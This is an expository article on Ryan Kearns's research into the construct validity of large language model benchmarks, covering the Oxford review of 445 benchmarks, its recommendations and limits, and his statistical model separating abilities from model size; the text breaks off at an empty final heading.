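# Ryan Kearns on the construct validity of large language model benchmarks

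## Who Ryan Kearns is and what construct validity means

Ryan Othniel Kearns is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society. He works on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. When a model scores well on a benchmark of mathematics problems, researchers usually report that it can reason mathematically. Kearns asks what justifies inferring a general ability from a score on particular problems.

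Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Kearns has two main works on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks. Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi, both at Oxford, led the review, and Kearns is the second of its 42 authors, so its judgments belong to the group. His master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), proposes a statistical method for estimating the abilities behind benchmark scores without confusing them with the size of the model.

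### Career and other papers

Kearns studied philosophy and computer science at Stanford University, where he wrote an honours thesis on trust. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) asked when a person A trusts B with a particular action X in particular circumstances, rather than what trust is in general. On his account, A must treat B's doing X as a means to one of A's own ends and must stop questioning whether B will do X in those circumstances. His opening example is a friend who got an American driving licence in a quiet suburb, borrowed Kearns's car and drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns went on lending him the car, but only for driving around the neighbourhood. He then applied the account to explainable AI, a field that tries to make the behaviour of models intelligible. He argued that the field sets out to increase users' trust without ever defining it.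 The driving example also illustrates the problem of his later work, because the friend had passed a test on suburban roads that didn't show he could drive in a city.

He also worked as a founding data scientist at Monte Carlo Data, a data-quality software company, and wrote three chapters of a textbook on data quality. He studied for his master's degree at Oxford from October 2024 to September 2025 and began his doctorate the next month under Mahdi, who had supervised the thesis. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Ryan Kearns* profile gives his field as "metrology", the scientific study of measurement. The word is usually used in physics and engineering, where people normally determine an instrument's errors before relying on it.

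The thesis won one of the Oxford Internet Institute's prizes in February 2026. In the announcement, *Introducing the 2025 MSc Thesis Prize Winners* (2026), Kearns said that "Evaluations are our 'telescopes' into this capability space" and that he hoped the thesis would help polish the lenses. The comparison fits because a flaw in a lens can look like a feature of the sky. But astronomers rarely doubt that the planet they are observing exists, whereas it is an open question whether "mathematical reasoning" is one thing inside a language model.

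Three of his other joint papers also deal with signals that people may read too much into. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can explain their own decisions. They had seven models predict, for instance, whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then asked what change to those details would have reversed the prediction. The models usually named changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models mostly named changes too small to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

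In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues gave 38 models 383 logic problems on which a formal theory of human reasoning predicts a specific mistake. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers, got no more of the problems right, but a larger share of their mistakes were the ones the theory predicts for people (a moderate rank correlation of 0.36). Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this. A later version, retitled *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, presents the result as a correlation and proposes no mechanism.

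The third paper is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. Kearns was one of its eight core contributors. The paper proposes replacing preference rankings and loosely written principles with "thick models of value", structured descriptions that can distinguish what a person values from an impulse or an addiction. In one of its examples, a chain of poor measurements turns a user's wish for meaningful connection into an engagement figure, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue.

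### The "evaluation crisis"

Language models beat the average person on so many benchmarks that some researchers worry about running out of hard ones. But evidence has also accumulated that the scores are unreliable. Kearns borrows the phrase "evaluation crisis" from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to describe this situation, and traces it to several separate faults.

The best-known problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them, so the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Another is selective reporting. Kearns's example is Chatbot Arena, where commercial developers have distorted the ranking by choosing which results to publish. Answer keys also contain mistakes made by the people who label the correct answers. Small changes in wording, such as paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem,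 can also change a score sharply.

No single correction would fix all of these problems. Contamination and selective reporting raise scores. A faulty answer key tends to lower the best models' scores, since it marks right answers wrong. If a model is sensitive to wording and gets 80% on one phrasing but 65% on another, it is unclear which score describes its ability.

Kearns's solution starts from the observation that users and policymakers care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. It needs that ability to file a tax return or teach a child, and benchmarks matter only as evidence of it. Psychologists have long had to work this way, using flawed questionnaires to study traits that nobody can observe directly.

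### Where construct validity comes from

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. One of its subcommittees came up with construct validity, and two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, then wrote the classic account of it, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct, such as anxiety, as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Kearns uses the word in the same way for the abilities of AI models, while Bean and colleagues prefer "phenomenon".

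A test needs construct validation when nobody accepts any single outcome or body of content as a full definition of the quality it is meant to measure, as with mathematical reasoning. Other tests don't need it. An employer who doesn't care about blocks can still ask applicants to manipulate them if the scores predict good work. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the words on a list can test a sample from the list.

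Cronbach and Meehl show the procedure with an invented test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That figure is enough to support a prediction about sweating, but not a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore checks other correlations. Scores correlate at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together these results support anxiety and count against ambition, which no single correlation could have done. When a language model scores highly on a mathematics benchmark, the obvious rival explanation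 is that it has seen the questions before, and investigators can test that explanation against further evidence in the same way.

The standard first used to check a new measure can also turn out to be worse than the measure. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. People first accepted it because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but it proved more consistent than that sense, and they now trust it more. This is partly because the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. No comparable theory explains what happens when a language model reasons. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that benchmarks need something similar, a "nomological network" of lawlike relations that tie a construct to other constructs and to things one can observe.

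### Kinds of validity

Researchers now sort the evidence for construct validity into different kinds, and Bean and colleagues used six of them in designing their review. Two of the examples below mention MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, and FrontierMath, a much harder set written by professional mathematicians.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look, at first sight, like a test of the phenomenon? | Word problems look like a test of mathematics; questions about the lives of mathematicians do not. |
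| Content | Do the tasks cover every important part of the phenomenon? | A "mathematics" benchmark made up of arithmetic leaves out geometry and proof. |
| Ecological | How closely does the test resemble the real situations to which people apply its results? | A medical exam question supplies all the relevant symptoms; a patient may forget one. |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast later performance? | Models that score higher on a coding benchmark go on to fix more faults in working software. |
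| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same phenomenon? | Models that do well on MATH also do well on FrontierMath. |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of different phenomena? | MATH scores follow FrontierMath scores more closely than they follow scores on a geography quiz. |

Kearns's thesis relies mostly on the last two. He credits them to Cronbach and Meehl, though Campbell and Fiske (1959) set them out under these names in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Campbell and Fiske stressed that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other things. Their classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they did with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the results gave no reason to treat social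 intelligence as a separate ability. Kearns makes the same point about AI. If MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on FrontierMath, the benchmarks may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks, and there is no basis for treating "mathematical reasoning" as a distinct ability. This is a real concern because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything.

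With both conditions in place, Kearns can answer the evaluation crisis. Researchers would be stuck if they had only one flawed mathematics benchmark, but they have many. He appeals to the law of large numbers to argue that the errors should average out over enough separate measurements.

How much averaging benchmark scores reduces error depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose *n* benchmarks measure the same ability, each with an error of variance σ². If the errors are uncorrelated, the average has an error variance of σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²[1/*n* + ρ(*n* − 1)/*n*], which never drops below ρσ². With ρ at 0.3, averaging ten benchmarks leaves 37% of the error variance of a single one, and averaging a thousand leaves 30%.

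Mistakes in answer keys are probably close to independent, since different people make them on different questions. Contamination probably isn't, because a developer who has included one public benchmark in the training data has very likely included others. A shared format causes a similar problem: Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and two multiple-choice benchmarks may agree partly because some models are good at multiple choice. Using many benchmarks therefore helps with some of the faults on Kearns's list but does less for others, and simply averaging the scores is not enough. His statistical model is more elaborate than an average, and it explicitly accounts for one shared influence, the size of the language model.

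### The four parts of a benchmark

Researchers can correlate scores only after many models have been tested on a benchmark. By then, its designers have made most of the choices that its validity depends on. To examine those choices, Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and consider these alongside the claim its makers base on the results. They illustrate this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

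The phenomenon is what the designers want to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is what the model has to do, here giving short answers to American grade-school word problems. For example, a problem might be "A farmer packs 84 eggs into boxes of six and sells each box for $2. How much money does she take?" The metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. GSM8K uses exact match, so "28" earns the point and any other answer earns nothing. A model that sets the problem up correctly but makes a mistake in the division scores the same as one that guesses wrong. A model that has memorised the answer gets full marks.

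The claim is what people take the score to mean. GSM8K's makers describe the problems as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models, which is much broader than the ability to solve grade-school word problems. Someone can accept that a high-scoring model solves these problems and still doubt that it reasons well about a contract or a diagnosis. The broader claim would need its own evidence, such as agreement between GSM8K scores and scores on reasoning tests that involve no arithmetic.

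## What the review of 445 benchmarks found and recommended

Bean and colleagues examined 445 papers, each introducing a benchmark, to learn how often designers support the claims they make for their benchmarks. Twenty-nine specialists in machine learning and language processing read the papers and coded them by answering a fixed list of questions about each one. Luc Rocher, also at Oxford, is a senior author of the study alongside Adam Mahdi, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025).

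### How the team chose and coded the papers

The team started from 46,114 papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. Many of these only used existing benchmarks to show that a new technique worked, so the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read each title and abstract and discard papers that created no benchmark, needed audio or video, or were mainly about something else. This left 522. The reviewers then read these papers, each in their own area, and kept 445.

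To check GPT-4o mini's choices, the researchers sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. Of the 10 papers the model kept from this sample, 8 belonged in the review, and it missed one of the 9 that belonged. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 84%. The human reviewers could remove papers the model had wrongly kept, but they never saw the ones it had wrongly discarded. The sample contained only nine papers that belonged, so it gives very little evidence of how many the model wrongly discarded overall.

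Each paper had one main reviewer. To check how much the answers depended on the reviewer, two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers. On 30 questions with fixed answers, they agreed 68.1% of the time on average. Bean and colleagues also report the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. The kappa is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by picking answers at random, and 1 if they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

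The average kappa was 0.524, which the authors call moderate, but it varied widely between questions. It was 0.61 for whether a paper compares models with people, but only 0.07 for whether a paper defines its phenomenon. Several of the review's main numbers come from questions on which the reviewers often disagreed.

Bean drafted the list of recommendations after reading 50 of the papers and going through the answers for all 445. Several of the authors then revised it over five meetings.

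### Phenomenon

Most papers (78.2%) define the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 52.2% of those definitions to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested, meaning that researchers use the term in several ways or have no clear definition of it. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. These figures imply that about 41% of all benchmarks have an agreed definition, 37% have a contested one and 22% have none.

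*When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a later opinion article by Bean, Hafner, Kearns and colleagues, put the result more strongly. It stated that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. That figure matches neither the 22% with no definition nor the 59% with no agreed one.

The likely source is the 47.8% figure, which the review gives as a share of definitions in its results and as a share of benchmarks in its recommendations. The team's coding data, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, suggest how the two got mixed up, because a reviewer marked C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, as having both no definition and a contested one. The review's appendix lists 225 contested cases, 203 agreed and 27 undefined, which again puts the contested share near half. If 47.8% is a share of all benchmarks, the 41–37–22 split no longer holds, and about half of benchmarks measure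 something whose meaning researchers dispute.

A contested definition can still be clear, since researchers can state exactly what they mean by "harmlessness" even if others mean something else. Bean and colleagues word the finding more carefully on the project's web page, writing that roughly half lack "clear, uncontested definitions".

All of these figures are unreliable, because the two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon. They would have agreed about 66% of the time if each had said "yes" to a random 78% of papers. It is safer to conclude that many benchmarks measure things without an agreed meaning than to rely on any of the percentages.

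The corresponding recommendation is to *define the phenomenon*, including what the benchmark leaves out. Where no consensus exists, designers can at least say what doesn't count. For example, LINGOLY, an earlier benchmark of linguistics puzzles that Bean also led, does not count repeating memorised answers as reasoning. Designers should also measure the parts of a phenomenon separately, since 61.2% of benchmarks treat their phenomenon as a composite. The reviewers counted 261 benchmarks that measured the parts separately and 46 that did not.

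GSM8K, the set of school word problems, does fairly well here, because its makers name both the phenomenon and the task. They also say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score can't show which a model lacks. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires.

### Task

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. The reviewers sorted tasks into four types and could assign more than one type to a benchmark, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

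| Type of task | Share of benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | under 10% | Turning a plain-English question into a correct database query |
| Partly real task | 32.3% | Carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website |
| Representative task | 36.9% | Answering exam-style science questions |
| Constructed task | 40.7% | Reading a fictional conversation and saying what each speaker believes |

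The reviewers found this question hard too. When two of them coded the same paper, they gave the same answer only 32% of the time. One reviewer classed RobustLR, a set of logic puzzles generated from templates, as representative, but noted that its synthetic nature was "very much limiting" its ecological validity (its resemblance to real use). The exact shares are therefore unreliable, though the reviewers would have to have made a great many mistakes for the true share to be a majority rather than "under 10%".

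An artificial task can also require skills unrelated to the phenomenon. About a fifth of benchmarks (21.1%) ask for answers in a structured format such as JSON, a strict notation for data. A model that solves a logic puzzle but misplaces a bracket gets no credit, so a model that is bad at JSON may score badly on every benchmark that requires it. Bean and colleagues therefore advise designers to *measure only the phenomenon*. Designers can test the formatting skill separately and compare the results, or let the model try again after a formatting error. If a benchmark needs background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, they can test that knowledge first and adjust the scores. Bean and colleagues also mention factor analysis, a statistical technique for identifying a few abilities behind many scores, which Kearns uses in his thesis.

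In GSM8K, the unwanted skill is arithmetic. Its makers gave their own model a calculator, but scores aren't comparable if other researchers don't do the same. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. In the egg problem above, "(84 ÷ 6) × 2" would then be marked correct.

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and a poor sample gives a misleading score. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% used only convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions are easy to get, and another 27.0% used it alongside other methods. Just 17.1% chose at least some of their questions at random from a defined range.

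The review's example of what can go wrong is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that contestants can handle on paper. Language models struggle more with large numbers, so a good score on AIME problems doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with larger ones. To *construct a representative dataset*, designers should define the range of possible questions and sample from it at random, or at random within each category. They should also include variations that people barely notice but that often cause models to fail, such as rewordings of a question. GSM8K's makers gave their question writers varied starting prompts and had people check the results, but they didn't include reworded versions.

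Many designers reuse questions from earlier benchmarks, though the review gives different figures in its results and its recommendations. The results give 42.6% for reused questions and 31.2% for questions generated by language models. The recommendations give 38.2% for reused data, including exams, and 47.5% for synthetic examples. For sampling methods, they mention only convenience sampling, at 27.0%. Reuse ties a new benchmark to choices that somebody else made for another purpose, and makes it more likely that models have already seen the questions.

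Bean and colleagues prefer new data, but say designers who reuse a dataset should acknowledge its limitations, explain what they changed and report how models score on both versions. In the opinion article, they are a little more favourable to reuse, because working on an existing dataset can also improve it. GSM8K's makers wrote their dataset from scratch.

New questions can still end up in training data, however, because even developers who act in good faith train on too much text to remove every test question from it. A subtler form of contamination can occur even when no model has trained on the questions. If researchers keep only the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

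Bean and colleagues advise designers to *prepare for contamination*. Designers can keep some questions secret, generate new ones with a program, or add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for in their training data. GSM8K has neither a canary string nor a secret set of questions. When other researchers wrote new, similar problems, models did markedly worse on them, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They don't report how many of the 445 benchmarks guard against it, because their questionnaire had no question about it.

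### Metric

Exact match, which GSM8K uses, is the most common scoring method. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% use it at least in part and 40.7% use it alone. Language models judge at least some answers in 17.1% of benchmarks, and 13.0% use human ratings.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Suppose two models answer 200 questions and score 80% and 83%. Each score has a standard error of nearly three percentage points (for the first, √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028), so the second model's higher score may be due only to the choice of questions.

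The 16.0% includes papers with uncertainty estimates as well as papers with tests, so the share that ran a test may be lower. The check on agreement between reviewers covered only questions with fixed answers. Reviewers answered this question in their own words, so it is unknown how consistently they coded it.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers *use statistical methods to compare models*. Designers should report and justify the number of questions, and give the uncertainty of every main score. GSM8K does this well, with a large set of questions and standard deviations over several runs. When a benchmark relies on human ratings, designers should also describe their raters and report how the ratings vary. Whether a joke is offensive, for example, depends partly on who is asked, and an average hides that disagreement.

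They should also *conduct an error analysis*, which means reading the wrong answers to find out why they are wrong. If most failures on a reasoning benchmark are failures of reasoning, that is evidence that the benchmark works, but if most are formatting mistakes, it needs changing. The review's example is a study of dangerous capabilities in which researchers ran the same tasks many times. The best results came from answers that the model was unlikely to give, so a single average score would have hidden that the model could do the tasks, even though it would usually fail them.

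GSM8K's makers published no error analysis. Other researchers later classified the mistakes models make on it and used the results to improve the models. As with contamination, the questionnaire had no item on error analysis, so this recommendation comes from Bean's reading and earlier research rather than from a count.

### Claim

About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to. A paper could meet this low standard by arguing that its tasks resemble real programming work. Fewer papers made comparisons that could have counted against the benchmark: 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 32.4% compared models with people.

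The review also reports that 31.2% of the benchmarks made a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the counts in its appendix suggest that this figure is too high. Reviewers marked 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves, and only 23, about 5%, as having compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. For a benchmark of medical exam questions, that would mean checking whether the models with the best scores also help doctors the most.

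The results were more favourable to the designers on the scope of their claims. Reviewers judged that the claims stayed within the paper's own definition in 435 cases and went beyond it in only 18, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time. But this test is easy to pass when the definition is vague. If designers set out to measure "reasoning" without saying what kind, a claim to have measured reasoning can hardly go beyond their definition.

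The last of the eight recommendations is to *justify construct validity*. Designers should explain each step from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the conclusion, compare their benchmark with others on the same subject, and acknowledge the trade-offs they made. For example, multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they are also easy to game and unlike most real uses of language models.

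GSM8K's creators explain how their problems improve on earlier datasets in quality and number, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They don't extend that conclusion to "logical reasoning", and they ask for more clarity when people interpret the scores that broadly.

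The team turned the recommendations into a 28-item checklist, with an interactive version online. They want designers to use it while planning a benchmark and then publish their answers, with a reason for each skipped item. They don't expect anyone to meet every item, since some, such as calculating confidence intervals for expensive models, may cost too much.

Little of this advice is new. In the opinion article, the authors quote an academic who reviewed their study and called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". That description is fair, but it makes the findings more worrying, because the benchmark papers had all passed peer review at leading conferences.

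### Limits of the review

Bean and colleagues looked only at papers from six conferences, and none from after 2024. Industry researchers are well represented, since 186 of the papers had authors from both companies and universities and 33 came from companies alone. But the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including its own worked example, GSM8K, which OpenAI published as a preprint.

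Every paper also counts equally, no matter how many developers report scores on its benchmark. The 16.0% therefore describes published benchmarks, and the share could be quite different among the few that companies quote when they release a model.

The review's broadest conclusion is that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The authors' opinion article specifies five areas, and a paper could easily fall short in one of them. If 60% of papers met each standard, and meeting one had no bearing on meeting another, only 8% would meet all five (0.6⁵). The finding is therefore compatible with most papers doing most things reasonably well.

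The review also coded how researchers designed and described their benchmarks, but it didn't measure how wrong any score is, or in which direction. A benchmark with no error bars may still rank models correctly. If a benchmark has a strict answer format and leaked questions, the format lowers scores and the leak raises them, and a questionnaire about the benchmark's design can't show which effect is larger.

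## Kearns's statistical model for separating ability from model size

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers design benchmarks. In his thesis, Kearns starts from the scores and tries to estimate the abilities behind them. The main obstacle is that larger language models, meaning those with more parameters (adjustable numbers), do better at nearly everything. Suppose that models with 70 billion parameters beat models with 7 billion at arithmetic, history and spotting sarcasm. Across a sample of models, scores on all three will rise and fall together, even if the tasks have nothing else in common. A researcher looking for a shared cause may then mistake the effect of size for "general ability".

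Two groups of researchers had already tried to extract abilities from benchmark scores. Those from psychology used latent factor models, and those from computer science used scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size or training compute. Kearns argues that each approach lacks something the other has.

### Latent factor models

In factor analysis, researchers fit a latent factor model to the scores and call the abilities behind them factors. For a single language model, the equation is

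*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of its scores on *p* benchmarks, and *f* is the list of its *k* abilities, with *k* smaller than *p*. *L* is a table of loadings, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each ability. A loading is how much a benchmark score rises when the ability rises by one unit. *e* is a list of errors, one for each benchmark, which covers quirks such as a confusing answer format.

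Researchers observe only *x*, but they do so for many language models, so software can find the loadings and error sizes that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. Kearns wants to see a convergent and discriminant pattern, such as two mathematics benchmarks loading heavily on one factor while a geography quiz doesn't.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the method to 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and "language modeling" (predicting the next word). Together these explained 82% of the variation in scores, and the researchers concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic". The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few language models. They left model size out of the analysis, but afterwards found that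 its logarithm correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modeling.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed results from 591 language models on 12 tests and reached a different conclusion. They expected to find four abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four gave no usable solution. They got an acceptable fit only with one general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The general factor, which they named "artificial general ability", explained 65.6% of the variation, whereas the equivalent factor in people usually explains 40 to 50%. They left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the language models learned in training.

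Kearns suspects that both studies simply found the effect of model size. His suspicion fits Ilić and Gignac better, because Burnell and colleagues found no dominant factor. Their largest factor explained 33% of the variation and the next explained 31%. But even Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of only 0.54 with parameter count, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for less than a third of its variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

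### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to forecast how larger language models would do on difficult tasks without paying to train any. Ordinary scaling laws work best within one family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, because each family turns training compute into performance at its own rate. Ruan and colleagues therefore placed a short list of abilities, *S*, between compute and performance:

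*S* ≈ *θ* log(*C*) + *ν*

*C* is the compute used in training, and *θ* and *ν* are constants for each family. An S-shaped curve then converts *S* into a score on the harder task.

To estimate *S*, they applied principal component analysis to the standard benchmark scores of 77 language models. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%.

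Principal component analysis has no error term (in the notation above, *e* is set to zero), so the effect of a confusing answer format ends up in the ability estimates. Kearns expects those estimates to fit the original benchmarks too closely and predict new ones less well.

Kearns also objects that the first component is largely a proxy for model size. This is partly deliberate, since Ruan and colleagues present their components as substitutes for scale. They show that within each model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. This helps with forecasting and is a problem only if someone interprets the component as an ability distinct from scale.

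### How the structured capabilities model works

Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, keeps the error term from factor analysis and adds size as an influence on the abilities. It has three steps. In the first, size predicts ability:

*f* = *w* log(*n*) + *u*

The number of parameters is *n*, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each ability. The remainder, *u*, is the part of each ability that size doesn't predict; without it, ability would be determined entirely by size.

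In the second step, abilities produce an underlying performance *y* on each task, through loadings and errors as before:

*y* = *Lf* + *e*

The third step converts *y* into a percentage of correct answers. A straight line won't do, because a language model that guesses on questions with five options still gets about 20%, and none can exceed 100%. Kearns uses a curve from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams:

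score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*α*(*y* − *β*)])

The guessing rate *c* is one divided by the number of options, *β* is the difficulty of the task, and *α* sets how steeply the score rises as *y* increases.

In an invented example, a single ability has a weight *w* of 0.5, and a task has five options, a loading of 0.8, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0. A language model has 8 billion parameters. With size counted in billions, log(8) is about 2.08, so the predicted ability is 1.04. The model's developers trained it unusually well, which makes *u* 0.26 and its ability 1.30. Multiplying by the loading gives 1.04, and a small formatting problem (*e* = −0.04) lowers *y* to 1.00. The score is 0.2 + 0.8/(1 + exp[−1]), or 78%.

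A second language model of the same size has a *u* of −0.26 and no formatting problem. Its ability is 0.78, its *y* is 0.62 and its score is 72%. Size can't explain the gap between the two models. One task isn't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from ability and how much from error, so the method needs many tasks.

Kearns's software could not fit the curve directly, so he used the curve's inverse to convert each score to *y* = *β* + (1/*α*) log[(score − *c*)/(1 − score)]. He then fitted the first two steps to the converted scores.

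### The data

The scores come from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models on Hugging Face. Its creators closed it in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't assess newer models' improved reasoning or their ability to act as agents. By then it covered 4,576 models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns dropped 181 models with incomplete results, leaving 4,395.

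He used BIG-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Its makers chose tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. His version has 19 multiple-choice subtasks, each with between 2 and 19 options. In one, the model must pick which of two sentences is sarcastic. In another, it must work out who is holding which ball after a series of swaps.

Models that did well on one subtask tended to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, though individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

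### Experiment A: does including size help?

Kearns first compared four statistical models, one for each combination of including or omitting the curve and language model size. Each had five factors, a number he chose by comparing the real data with random data. The table shows three of the four. "Shared variance" is the variation that subtasks have in common, and R² is the proportion of a factor's variation that language model size accounts for.

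| | No curve, no size | Curve, no size | Curve and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variance explained by the largest factors | 72%, 16% | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| R² of those factors with size | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | not comparable | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | not comparable | 222,703 | 219,439 |

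AIC and BIC, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, reward a statistical model for fitting the data and penalise it for complexity:

AIC = 2*d* − 2 ln(*ℓ*)

BIC = *d* ln(*m*) − 2 ln(*ℓ*)

Here, *d* is the number of quantities the software estimates, *m* is the number of language models, and *ℓ* is the likelihood, or how probable the observed scores are under the best-fitting version. Including size adds five weights, one per factor, which raises the penalty by 10 points on AIC and about 42 on BIC. Both criteria still improved by more than 3,200, so size is clearly informative about the scores.

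The version with size had a slightly worse absolute fit, as measured by RMSEA, which is the mismatch between the correlations that a statistical model implies and those in the data. Both versions are well within the usual limit of 0.10. The version with size probably did worse because it must also explain the link between size and all 19 subtasks through only five abilities, and size may affect some subtasks in ways that those abilities don't capture.

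### Is general ability only size?

In the first row of the table, the plain statistical model has one dominant factor, which explains 72% of the shared variance, while the structured capabilities model has none. Kearns draws the stronger conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size, and that the general ability that Ilić and Gignac reported is best explained the same way.

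The middle column is evidence against this. The dominant factor had already split into almost the same three pieces when the model included the curve but not size. The curve therefore seems to have caused the split, perhaps because the conversion stretches out scores near the guessing rate and near 100%, which changes the correlations between easy and hard subtasks.

The new factors also still correlate with model size, because every ability score includes *w* log(*n*). One has an R² of 0.55, higher than the 0.47 of the factor that Kearns dismisses as a proxy for size. Comparing ability apart from size would require the remainder, *u*.

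An earlier step in the thesis is more informative. Kearns removed the effect of model size from the subtask scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the tendency for models to do well across subtasks remained. That remainder could be a general ability, but it could also reflect the amount and quality of training data, which parameter counts don't measure.

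The absence of a dominant factor also doesn't show that there is no general ability. In this kind of factor analysis, many tables of loadings fit the data equally well, and researchers choose one that is easy to interpret. That choice can spread a general factor over several correlated ones. A direct test would compare a model that has only specific factors with one that adds a general factor, but Kearns's four statistical models don't include that comparison.

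Later evidence has not settled the dispute. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks, in which a single factor explained 75% of the variation. The paper interprets this as strong evidence of general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But the analysis used only benchmark scores, so model size could still explain part of the factor.

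### What the three factors might be

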